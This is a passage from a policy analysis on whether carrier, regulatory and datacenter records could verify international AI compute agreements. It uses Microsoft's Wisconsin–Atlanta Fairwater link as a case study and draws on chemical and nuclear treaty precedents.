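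American records may be the best check on Emirati ones for the Abu Dhabi campus. OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, so their engineers should know which other sites it exchanges data with. Cisco will have order and delivery records for the equipment it supplies. The United States controls the export of the chips, so its government could demand a list of the cluster's external links as a condition of an export license, then compare it with what e& and du report. It has no similar source for a Chinese cluster that runs on Chinese chips and Huawei's transmission equipment.

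## One announced link traced through the records

The records described so far are easier to compare when they all concern the same link. This section uses the one Microsoft announced in November 2025 between two AI datacenters of a design it calls Fairwater, one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and the other near Atlanta. Microsoft has published more about this link than most developers publish about theirs, so we can ask what the records would show if it had published nothing.

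### What Microsoft has announced

Microsoft is clearest about the link's purpose. It describes a dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network), that lets Fairwater sites in different states train a model together. It expects the network to support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters and lists OpenAI among the network's users. In *Satya Nadella*, Patel's interview with Microsoft's chief executive at the Atlanta site, Nadella said that one training job could combine the computing power of both regions, but that the sites would also generate data and run finished models. In these statements, neither Microsoft nor Nadella names a model that the two sites have trained together.

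The announcements don't include a distance. GeekWire reported roughly 700 miles, but the cable is probably longer because a land route has to go around the southern end of Lake Michigan.

Microsoft's two descriptions of the fiber don't quite match. Its blog post calls the 120,000 fiber miles new, while its news feature gives the same figure for the AI network and says some of that network's cables are old. Both can be right only if the 120,000 miles excludes the older cables. Some of those cables may date from a period when, according to an older Microsoft post, the company was investing heavily in dark fiber on land. Microsoft doesn't say in either description how much of the fiber lies between Wisconsin and Georgia.

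Microsoft hasn't published a capacity for the link either. During the tour that Patel recorded, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, mentioned a "one petabit network" (1,000 terabits per second), but he was describing the connection between the Atlanta site and another one under construction nearby. He gave no figure when he discussed the long link to Wisconsin.

The only estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) puts the planned capacity between Microsoft's major AI regions at over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10,000. At 30 terabits per second per fiber pair, the lower figure would require ten pairs. At that capacity, exchanging a trillion-parameter model would take about a twentieth of a second, and exchanging a 100-trillion-parameter model would take about five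 seconds. The higher figure is more than double the roughly 4,000 terabits per second that Microsoft gave in late 2025 for its entire wide area network, so it looks like a long-term limit rather than a plan for the next year.

The link's start date is hard to fix. In November 2025, Microsoft wrote that the two sites "are directly connected to each other". The Atlanta site had begun operating in October, but the Wisconsin one had not. Microsoft had promised it for early 2026 in *Made in Wisconsin*, and TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reports that Microsoft finished starting up the equipment there in April. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported the building complete on June 23. The fiber could well have been ready in November, but the Fairwater machines at its two ends probably couldn't have trained a model together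 until the following spring.

### What American records could add

The two endpoints are fairly easy to find. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that each Fairwater chip building holds more than 150,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips and draws about 300 megawatts. They credit local disclosures for a site plan of the Wisconsin campus. A monitor would need evidence from telecom records that the two places are connected.

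Federal licensing would supply no records of the link, because section 214 of the Communications Act does not cover fiber that Microsoft runs for itself, and a carrier that built part of the route for Microsoft would have blanket authority to do so.

State certificates would be little better as evidence of the link, because a carrier with statewide authority can generally add a route without applying again. A fairly direct land route from Wisconsin to Georgia would cross Illinois, Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee. State files do contain details of corporate structure. For example, a Lumen Technologies filing with the utility commission in Pennsylvania, which is not on that route, sets out which subsidiaries the company owns through which holding companies. Microsoft would appear in such files only if it had a subsidiary with carrier status, as Meta does.

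Securities law gives Microsoft little reason to mention the link. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put Microsoft's gross profit at $194 billion for its 2025 financial year, so a fiber contract worth $1 billion would equal about half a percent of that. A carrier has more reason to mention a deal, but it can do so without naming the buyer. Lumen Technologies (2026) told its shareholders that the buyers of its private fiber networks were "hyperscalers, neo clouds, social platforms, and AI companies".

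We know that one of those hyperscalers is Microsoft because Microsoft and Lumen chose to announce it. Microsoft (2024) said that Lumen would strengthen the connections between Microsoft's datacenters using existing fiber and new fiber on existing and new routes. The July 2024 date fits a link that Microsoft announced 16 months later. But the press release gives no evidence that the Lumen fiber serves Fairwater. It gives no route, endpoint, capacity or price, and Microsoft has more than 400 datacenters.

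Lumen might not be involved at all. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) say in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that hyperscalers prefer to build their own long-distance networks and deal directly with construction companies and equipment makers.

Carrier maps would show which companies have fiber along the corridor, and therefore whom to ask, but not which of them, if any, serves Microsoft. The link's path might also be impossible to determine over a route this long, as it was for some of the long links Bozkurt and colleagues studied.

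If the FCC repeated its 2015 collection, it would receive street-level maps from competitive carriers along most of the route, with gaps in rural areas where small telephone companies operate. The link could still go unreported, because a carrier could often leave out fiber it had leased to Microsoft under an IRU, and Microsoft could argue that it had nothing to report. Any dark fiber that was reported might not have a useful bandwidth figure.

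The collection would also come late. The FCC took 26 months from its vote in December 2012 to the last filing deadline. At that pace, a collection ordered on the day of Microsoft's announcement would be complete around January 2028.

So none of these American records has to include what Microsoft announced. The best independent sign of the link came from analysts. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to connect several very large campuses and train models across them. Microsoft announced more than a year later that it had joined the first two.

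### The same link in Britain, Germany or China

A British version of the link would have to be shorter, because a straight line of 700 miles would not fit on the British mainland. Ofcom could order Microsoft, every carrier along the route and the makers of the transmission equipment to describe the link, and together they could answer all the questions about its route, user, capacity and dates. But Ofcom would need a purpose that the Communications Act allows, and would have to know enough about the link to ask. It would receive none of this information routinely, and it would have to keep most of the answers confidential.

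Germany is also too small to contain a link of this length, so the link would cross a border and the German infrastructure atlas would cover only part of it. The atlas would probably show any large carrier's fiber on the German stretch, unless the regulator had withheld the route for security reasons. It might not show fiber that Microsoft had laid for itself.

The EU's datacenter database would include a site's provisioned bandwidth, which no American record does. A site with a connection of 300 terabits per second would have to report at least 37,500 gigabytes per second in each direction, more than 20,000 times as much as the Verizon site near Paris. If two enormous AI datacenters both reported such figures, an official would have an obvious reason to ask whether they were connected, although the figures would not prove it. The first report would understate the capacity because the form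 asks for an annual average. The European Commission's 2026 changes would remove the bandwidth figure altogether.

A link of the same length in China would stretch about as far as from Beijing to Shanghai. A cloud company in Microsoft's position normally could not lay its own cable and would have to lease one from a state-controlled carrier, which should have a contract that names the customer and both endpoints. The ministry could ask for the contract, but it might not include a data rate if the fiber was dark. A foreigner would probably see only what the carrier or its equipment suppliers chose to advertise.

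The table summarizes these cases, assuming that Microsoft uses a mix of its own fiber and dark fiber from carriers. The marks are based on the filing rules and legal powers, not on a search of the files. "Yes" means that the source would be enough to answer the question for this link.

| Source | Does the link exist? | Where does it end? | Who uses it? | What is its capacity? | When did it start? | Who may see the record? |
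|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own announcements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Public |
| US federal licensing | No | No | No | No | No | Public |
| US state certificates | No | No | No | No | No | Public |
| US securities filings | No | No | Partly | No | No | Public |
| US carrier maps | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Public |
| A repeat of the FCC's 2015 collection | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Regulator only |
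| Answers to an order from Ofcom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regulator only |
| Germany's infrastructure atlas | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Regulator and approved users |
| EU datacenter database before the 2026 changes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Regulator only |
| Chinese carriers' answers to their ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Regulator only |

Apart from Microsoft's own announcements, every source with a "yes" is one that a regulator has to request, and outsiders can't see the answers.

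### Why the records differ

What carriers have on record depends mainly on whether the developer buys the link or builds it. Suppose Microsoft wanted 300 terabits per second between the two sites. If it bought lit service in wavelengths of 400 gigabits per second, one or more carriers would have orders for 750 of them, each listing an address at both ends and a start date. If it leased dark fiber, a carrier would have a contract for about 20 strands. If it laid its own cable, carriers might have no record of it.

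Whether the fiber is dark or lit mostly affects what the records can show about capacity. Patel and colleagues calculate that one fiber pair could carry about 122 terabits per second, using 152 wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second each, but network owners often light only a few wavelengths at first. So even an accurate count of Microsoft's strands would leave a wide range of possible capacities.

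When the customer runs the equipment, it can also change capacity without any new paperwork outside the company. Microsoft's *Boosting our connectivity with our own next-generation optical network* describes how, on the network that serves its employees, the company can activate new circuits itself in a day, without negotiating with carriers, where this used to take months. The AI WAN is a different network, but the same advantage should apply there.

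A one-time collection is therefore a poor way to track capacity. An ongoing requirement to report changes would suit networks like this better, but companies would have to report often, because an annual form could miss a link that Microsoft enlarged in January and used until the autumn.

It also matters whether buyers have to report as well as sellers. The FCC collected data from both so it could check one side's figures against the other's. For a link like Fairwater's, the buyer's report could also show which pieces belong together, since Microsoft may be the only company that knows.

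The contract may also name a company other than the one that uses the link. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that QTS, a datacenter developer, built the Georgia site for Microsoft, and that both sites serve OpenAI. A local fiber company in Georgia might therefore have QTS as its customer, a long-distance carrier might have Microsoft, and neither might have any record of OpenAI.

If Microsoft built a stretch itself, there would be no seller's records to check Microsoft's against. Records from the makers of the transmission equipment could partly replace them, but of the powers described so far, only Ofcom's clearly covers those companies.

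### Two effects of opening the market

Under the old American telephone monopoly, AT&T would probably have owned all of a line from Milwaukee to Atlanta, and would have named both cities in its application to the FCC. With competition, many companies now own fiber, so the paperwork for one link may be spread over several of them. The FCC also saw less need to approve each line once carriers competed, and stopped asking for applications.

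But competition also gave companies reasons to publish. Lumen reports the value of its private networks because shareholders want to know how the company will grow. Microsoft showed a podcaster around its new datacenter because it competes with Google and Amazon for customers. SemiAnalysis sells data on more than 5,000 datacenters to clients who need to know what their rivals and suppliers are building. A state monopoly would have had less need to do any of this, and its employees and suppliers would have had fewer places to take what they knew.

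These effects help different people. A regulator that can compel answers has an easier job with three carriers to question than with hundreds. An outsider with no legal powers can learn more in a competitive market, because rivals, investors and suppliers all publish pieces of information that can be compared. These pieces tend to show whether a link exists and who uses it. They reveal much less about its route or capacity, which companies regard as trade secrets, and they are biased toward links that someone wants to advertise.

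Rivalry also helps outsiders in China, where ZTE announced a first route and Huawei, its competitor, published a brochure. So the benefit probably depends more on rivalry among companies than on who owns the network.

### What a missing record means

If an inspector searches a set of records for a link between two datacenters and finds nothing, how much that should count as evidence against a link depends on how complete the records are. Suppose the inspector first thought there was a 20% chance of a link. Finding nothing lowers that to about 2% if the records contain 90% of such links, but only to about 19% if they contain 5%. American licensing files are closer to the second case, so finding no link in them is very weak evidence that two sites aren't connected.

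Average coverage would overstate the chance of finding a deliberately hidden link in carrier contracts. The contracts might cover 90% of all inter-site links in a country, with the other 10% on private cables. A developer that wanted to avoid detection would choose a private cable if it could, and the contracts would not include that link.

Searching more types of records helps less when they miss links for the same reason. A cable that Microsoft lays for its own use can be missing from licensing files and from carriers' contracts, accounts and maps because no carrier is involved. If five types of records each missed half of all links independently, only one link in 32 would escape all five, but if they all missed the same half, half would escape every search, and four more empty searches would add no evidence to the first.

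Finding no trace of a link is stronger evidence when a link would have been hard to keep out of the records. A low figure for a site's total bandwidth, if it was reported honestly, rules out a large link because the total includes every connection. In China, finding no lease between two of a cloud company's sites would be stronger evidence than in the United States, since a law-abiding company would normally need a lease to connect them. If Ofcom lawfully asked Microsoft whether two of its British sites had a private link, a signed "no" would be better evidence than finding nothing in all the public American records in the table, because a manager who knowingly gave a false answer would risk prison.

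## Whether a treaty could require carriers to disclose their records

Ofcom could order the owner of two British datacenters to describe a private link between them, but no foreign government could. A treaty could give other countries some access to the information Ofcom obtains. Governments already collect confidential records from chemical and nuclear companies and pass them to international bodies, so a treaty can require disclosure of company records. But these precedents are weaker evidence that carriers are the best companies to ask.

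### How two treaties reach company records

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers some chemicals that also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into some inks but can also be turned into mustard gas. The Convention therefore requires governments to formally declare to a treaty body how much of such chemicals their industries make, use and trade. Because it binds states rather than companies, each state has to pass laws that make its companies report.

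Congress passed such a law in 1998. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne of thiodiglycol in a year must report it by the end of February and keep the supporting records for five years. Importers and exporters of more than a tonne must report too. The State Department then sends the national declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

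American law exempts the companies' confidential information from freedom of information requests, and the OPCW has its own classification levels. The OPCW can keep information confidential for a long time. Its report on 2024 still doesn't name one of the eight countries that had declared chemical weapons, because that country asked it not to (OPCW, 2025).

OPCW inspectors visit a sample of the declared sites. If an American company refuses to let them in, the government can seek a warrant. But the law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

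Britain has a similar system. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) says that officials contact about 350 organisations a year and that the duty to report covers universities and individuals as well as companies.

The nuclear precedent is the Additional Protocol, an agreement many countries have signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to supplement its ordinary inspections. Under a 2006 law, American companies report activities such as making centrifuge parts, even if they handle no nuclear material. They also report exports of listed equipment every quarter, and the government gives the IAEA the type, quantity, destination and date. The IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm these details.

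IAEA inspectors can visit at short notice, but the host country may limit what they see to protect commercial secrets, an arrangement called managed access. The United States also excludes anything with direct national security significance. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI governance.

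| Step | Chemical weapons | Nuclear equipment | Equivalent for inter-site links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty | States declare production, use and trade | States declare research, manufacturing and exports | States would declare links above a set capacity |
| American law | Act of 1998 | Act of 2006 | A new act, or new rules under the FCC's existing powers |
| Company reports | Yearly | Yearly, with exports every quarter | From carriers, datacenter owners or both |
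| Confidentiality | National exemption and OPCW classification | National exemption and IAEA rules | Similar rules, with extra protection for cable routes |
| Checks | Comparison of importers' and exporters' figures, and inspections | Confirmation by the importing country on request, and inspections | Comparison of reports from both ends, and inspection of records |

Both treaties get their information mainly from the companies that make, use or trade the goods, rather than from the railways and shipping lines that move them. A telecom carrier is more like a shipping line than a chemical plant, so the closest equivalent to the existing duties would fall on datacenter owners. However, carriers keep better records than most shipping lines, because a carrier may maintain the same fiber for one customer for 20 years, while a shipping line's job ends on delivery.

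### How well the chemical system works

Some countries have never completed the legal steps needed to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. By the end of 2024, according to the OPCW, 164 of the 193 members had reported passing an implementing law, and only 128 of those laws covered all the basic measures. Of the 102 countries that submitted declarations on their past activities that year, 76 met the deadline.

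The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can inspect 5,072 industrial sites and inspected 200 in 2024. Sites handling the most dangerous chemicals had a 39% chance of a visit. General chemical plants, the largest category, had a 3% chance, equivalent to about one visit every 32 years. Inspectors recommended adding information to the site's declaration in 108 of the 200 cases. Errors in declarations also led them to inspect three general plants that were not subject to inspection. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but none did in 2024.

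Importing and exporting countries each declare their trade, so the OPCW can compare their figures. For 2023, countries declared 807 transfers of the less tightly controlled chemicals (Schedules 2 and 3 of the Convention) that were large enough to compare, and the two sides' figures disagreed for 567 of them (70%). The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives 581 of 817 (71%) for 2019, so the rate hardly changed over four years of follow-up.

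The OPCW counts a disagreement only if the gap exceeds the reporting threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals, so the disagreements are too large to be rounding errors. But most seem to have mundane explanations. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes the usual ones, and many have a close equivalent in telecoms.

| Why two countries' figures disagree | How the same thing could happen with a link |
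|---|---|
| One country reports kilograms and the other tonnes | One company reports gigabits per second and the other gigabytes |
| A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January | A carrier hands over fiber in December and the customer first uses it in January |
| The exporter names a country the goods only passed through | A carrier names the company that resold the fiber |
| One side counts a whole mixture instead of the controlled chemical in it | One side counts a whole cable instead of the customer's strands |
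| Several small shipments fall below a national threshold that applies to each company separately | Several carriers each supply capacity below the threshold |

Countries' declarations matched far more often for Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous ones. Of the 29 transfers declared for 2023, both countries declared 28. These transfers are rare, and both countries must normally notify the OPCW of each one 30 days in advance. For the other chemicals, countries submit yearly national totals, so a mistake in one shipment can be hard to find.

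A treaty on links would work better if companies reported each link separately, with a shared identifier, rather than totals for each country or company. The heise online article *With one language* describes a proposed common format for fiber data, the Open Fibre Data Standard, which could prevent some errors. The standard's backers include the World Bank and the Internet Society, but few networks used it at the time of the article.

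The error rate determines how much an inspector can learn from a mismatch. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has understated a link, and that understating it would always produce a mismatch. If 70% of honest pairs of reports also disagree, a mismatch raises the chance only to about 7%. If one honest pair in 29 disagrees, it raises the chance to about 60%. A link that both sides leave out produces no mismatch, whatever the error rate.

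### What telecom treaties require

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, already runs a compulsory register of radio frequencies. Governments must notify it of frequencies that could interfere with another country's services or that carry international communications. Light in a fiber doesn't interfere with other signals, so governments never had the same reason to register cables.

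The ITU's constitution calls on governments to ensure good channels for international communication, and its International Telecommunication Regulations cover international services. Neither requires carriers to disclose who leases their fiber, and a link between Wisconsin and Georgia is domestic.

The constitution also protects the secrecy of international correspondence. This is unlikely to prevent disclosure of a link's capacity and endpoints, which reveal nothing about the messages it carries. Governments even reserve the right to hand over the correspondence itself to carry out other treaties they have joined.

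The World Trade Organization's (WTO) rules are mainly meant to help foreign companies compete. Members must publish the conditions for using public telecom networks, including prices, technical interfaces and any licensing requirements. Many have also promised that dominant carriers will publish either their interconnection agreements or a standard offer. A foreign carrier can learn from this information what it would pay to connect, but not which datacenters a rival has already connected.

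Two exceptions to the WTO's services agreement let governments withhold sensitive information. One covers confidential information whose disclosure would harm law enforcement, the public interest or a company's legitimate commercial interests. The other covers information whose disclosure a member "considers contrary to its essential security interests", which gives each government a lot of room to decide for itself. Together, the exceptions could cover most of what an inspector would want to know about a link.

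These exceptions don't prevent governments from sharing the data under another treaty, but they suggest what governments would ask for in negotiating one. If an AI agreement copied the security exception, a government could withhold records of the links it most wanted to hide. The drafters would therefore need narrower wording and some way to challenge a refusal.

### The ITU's map of the world's fiber

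The ITU has tried to map the world's land fiber without compelling carriers to disclose data. In a trial in late 2011, it used public information to map about 187,000 route km belonging to 19 carriers in 13 countries. Its 2013 method combines public information with data requested from carriers and maps from organisations that have done similar work. The ITU estimated that 25% to 40% of the data was already public, though there was no public data for some countries.

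The database behind the ITU's map has fields for capacity and for the number of fibers in a cable, so the ITU evidently thought some carriers would supply this information. But it planned to keep those details off the public map, asked carriers only for what they were willing to give, and excluded anything they considered confidential. Under the ITU's validation procedure, only networks cleared as "PUBLIC" can appear on the public map.

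The map would be a poor basis for checking compliance. Its lines are approximate paths between towns, and a carrier can withhold a route without giving a reason. The ITU says that such a map can never be fully complete, accurate or up to date. It also treats the network's owner as the main authority on whether the map is right, which makes sense for a development project but doesn't help inspectors check a company that has something to hide.

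There is no overall figure for the share of the world's fiber on the ITU's map. A 2022 ITU catalogue entry describes collection and validation as still in progress. For Africa, heise online reports that years of work had captured about 70% of the fiber. The ITU's *Network and Digital Infrastructure* page reports that more recent work mapped over 63,000 km in 16 West African countries that had lacked accurate data.

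Voluntary requests can also go unanswered. In 2021, the ITU contacted 147 countries about their own broadband mapping systems and held meetings with 19.

The ITU aims to find places without good internet access, so it has little reason to record which company uses each fiber strand. Its current platform, *BBMaps*, shows datacenters and fiber routes, but not which datacenters are privately linked. The ITU could still supply an AI treaty with standard definitions and formats, since it already deals with almost every government's telecom officials.

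### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) says governments would need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AI systems can do.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret datacenters. They propose limiting data flow close to the chips. For instance, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but an outside connection just large enough to send text answers to users. The group couldn't exchange gradients efficiently with another site, even if the building had a 30-terabit link. Inspectors who could enforce this limit wouldn't need a carrier's records for those chips, but they would still need a way to find undeclared chips.

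*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: features built into chips, network taps on the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Carriers' records are not among them. The closest is the network tap, which an inspector would attach to equipment in the datacenter.

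Baker and colleagues treat hidden datacenters and large scattered collections of chips as a separate problem from misuse of declared ones. Carriers could help with hidden sites, because such a site may need a link to another site and might buy it from a carrier.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes furthest in covering network links. It would have governments put every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips into a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work together, so two distant sites can count as one cluster.

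This rule closes a loophole in the draft, which bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit, so they consider smaller clusters fairly safe to leave unmonitored. But ten clusters of 16 could reach it in about ten weeks if they worked together efficiently.

The limit of 25 gigabits per second would, on its own, miss some training across sites. Google's run across four regions used only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Scaling up Google's bandwidth estimates suggests that the low-communication method would stay under the limit for models of up to roughly 150 to 735 billion parameters, depending on how long each step takes. The draft's rule about chips networked to work together would still cover these cases, but an inspector can't tell from a carrier's order form what the chips at each end are doing.

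If a treaty used the limit for carriers' reports, carriers would also have to report many ordinary connections, because nearly every wavelength sold to a bank or an internet provider would exceed it. A limit of several terabits per second would produce a much shorter list but miss most low-communication training.

The draft treaty would require governments to submit a register of their clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would include the chips' "associated interconnects", but it isn't clear whether this covers a cable to another city or only the network within the cluster. The treaty body could also restrict bandwidth between chips, or between chips and their datacenter's network.

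The draft's articles on locating and monitoring chips rely on tools such as sales records, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers, and put no duty on carriers. The draft also forbids owners from joining small groups of chips into a larger cluster, and carriers' records would be another way to check that owners comply.

### The argument for a duty on carriers

The case for involving carriers is that they know their customers and circuits, and states can compel the carriers on their territory to answer. A treaty can therefore require states to obtain the facts about inter-site links from carriers.

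The best-supported claim is that states can compel carriers to disclose their records. The FCC has collected maps and bills from hundreds of companies, and governments will pass new reporting laws when they want an agreement to work, as they did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some existing powers would need to change, since Ofcom can share what it collects only for certain purposes. Countries could also join a disclosure treaty without passing the necessary laws, as some have done with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

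Carriers know much less about the links that matter most, because the largest AI developers tend to use dark fiber or their own cables. A treaty that required only carriers to disclose their records would therefore reveal a lot about small AI companies but much less about Microsoft or Google.

Requiring carriers to disclose their records could also push developers that want to evade a cap to build their own fiber. China's rule that cloud companies must lease their lines would limit this, but other countries might be unwilling to ban private networks just to make an AI treaty work.

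Even accurate records have to reach the treaty body through a government. When one country exports a chemical to another, both governments report the shipment, so the treaty body can compare their reports. The chemical precedent is weaker for inter-site links because most of them have both ends in one country. If Microsoft and a carrier both report the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta, both reports go to the US government, and a foreign inspector sees only what that government forwards.

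State-owned carriers make the problem worse, since they would be reporting on their own government. Under Chinese data law, China's carriers would also need their government's approval to send many of their records abroad. But a government with private carriers could also leave a link out of its declaration.

Such a problem can last for years, as it did in Syria. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW was still trying to resolve gaps in Syria's declarations when the government fell in December 2024. The OPCW knew that something was wrong and had a team devoted to it, but could not establish the full facts while the government did not cooperate.

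Pooling the maps creates a separate danger, because someone who stole a file of every major cable in a country could work out which few conduits to cut to do the most damage. The FCC's collection raised the same concern. A treaty body's staff would come from many countries, including rivals, and no one could undo a leak.

Governments have nevertheless exchanged secrets of this kind. Scher and colleagues point out that the START I treaty of 1991 included a classified agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their strategic nuclear weapons. But both parties were governments, and each wanted the other's information enough to give up its own.

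*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) studies how verification could work for several kinds of AI agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes in its announcement of the report that a scheme that is reasonable for aggregate road traffic patterns may be impractical for state secrets. Cable records span the same range of sensitivity. The total capacity of a commercial datacenter is fairly harmless, but the exact path of a cable to a military base may be among a country's most sensitive facts.

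### A narrower duty

A treaty can avoid much of the security risk by not requiring carriers to disclose cable routes. Inspectors checking a limit on training need a link's endpoints, user, capacity and dates, but rarely its route. A list of buildings and circuit numbers, which often sufficed in the ATIS study of banks' circuits, would be far less useful to a saboteur than a map of the streets the cables run under.

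The main duty to disclose could then fall on datacenter owners, as it does on chemical plants. Each owner of a large AI site would list every outside connection above a threshold, with the building at the other end, the supplier, the number of fiber strands and the capacity of the installed equipment. Owners who rent out space would also have to list their customers' own connections. Scher and colleagues' register could do this if its drafters defined "associated interconnects" to include connections between sites.

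Requiring datacenter owners to disclose their network connections would cover private networks and dark fiber, which the owners know about even when no carrier does. These disclosures would also be easier to check than carrier records. Every cable has to enter the building, so inspectors who are already there to count chips could also count the fiber strands and transmitters.

The treaty body would use carrier records mainly to check what datacenter owners declare. The Additional Protocol is a useful model because the importing country confirms a shipment only when the IAEA asks. Similarly, the treaty body could pick a datacenter and require every carrier in the area to produce its contracts, orders and acceptance tests for fiber that ends at that datacenter. If a carrier had a contract for 20 strands and the owner had declared eight, inspectors would know to ask about the other 12.

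Limiting requests to particular sites would also keep the number of records manageable. Inspectors could leave out the thousands of wavelengths that connect banks and internet providers, and no one would need to assemble a map of the whole country. At the ATIS study's cost per circuit, a few hundred requests a year would come to several million dollars.

Inspectors should choose the sites themselves and see the original records, because a government summary could omit the same link that the government's declaration did. They could read the records at the carrier's office without taking copies, under rules like those of the FCC's secure data center. Managed access would let the carrier redact the names of unrelated customers. The government could still tell the carrier to hide a file, but it would have to do so before it knew which sites the inspectors would pick, and more people would have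 to keep the secret.

New technology might reduce how much the inspectors need to see. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without states or companies exposing their secrets. For example, a carrier could give the treaty body a cryptographic fingerprint of its records every month. A properly made fingerprint reveals nothing about the records, but it no longer matches if someone alters them, so inspectors could tell if the carrier later removed a contract. The fingerprint wouldn't help if the carrier had never recorded the contract.

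Reports would need to arrive faster than they do under either existing treaty. The Additional Protocol gives governments 60 days after each quarter to report exports. On that schedule, a link that opened on January 1 might not be reported until May 30, and a 100-day training run that started the same day would have ended in April. The 30-day notice for the most dangerous chemicals is a better model for new fiber links, which take months to arrange. For wavelengths that a carrier can switch on within minutes, requiring the carrier to keep its logs for several years would be more practical.

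Asking carriers about particular sites works only if the inspectors know at least one end of a link. If a declared datacenter has an unexplained connection, the carrier's contract can lead them to the warehouse at the other end. If both ends are secret and the cable is private, no owner or carrier will have reported anything, and the inspectors would first have to find one of the sites through its chips, its power supply or someone who worked there.
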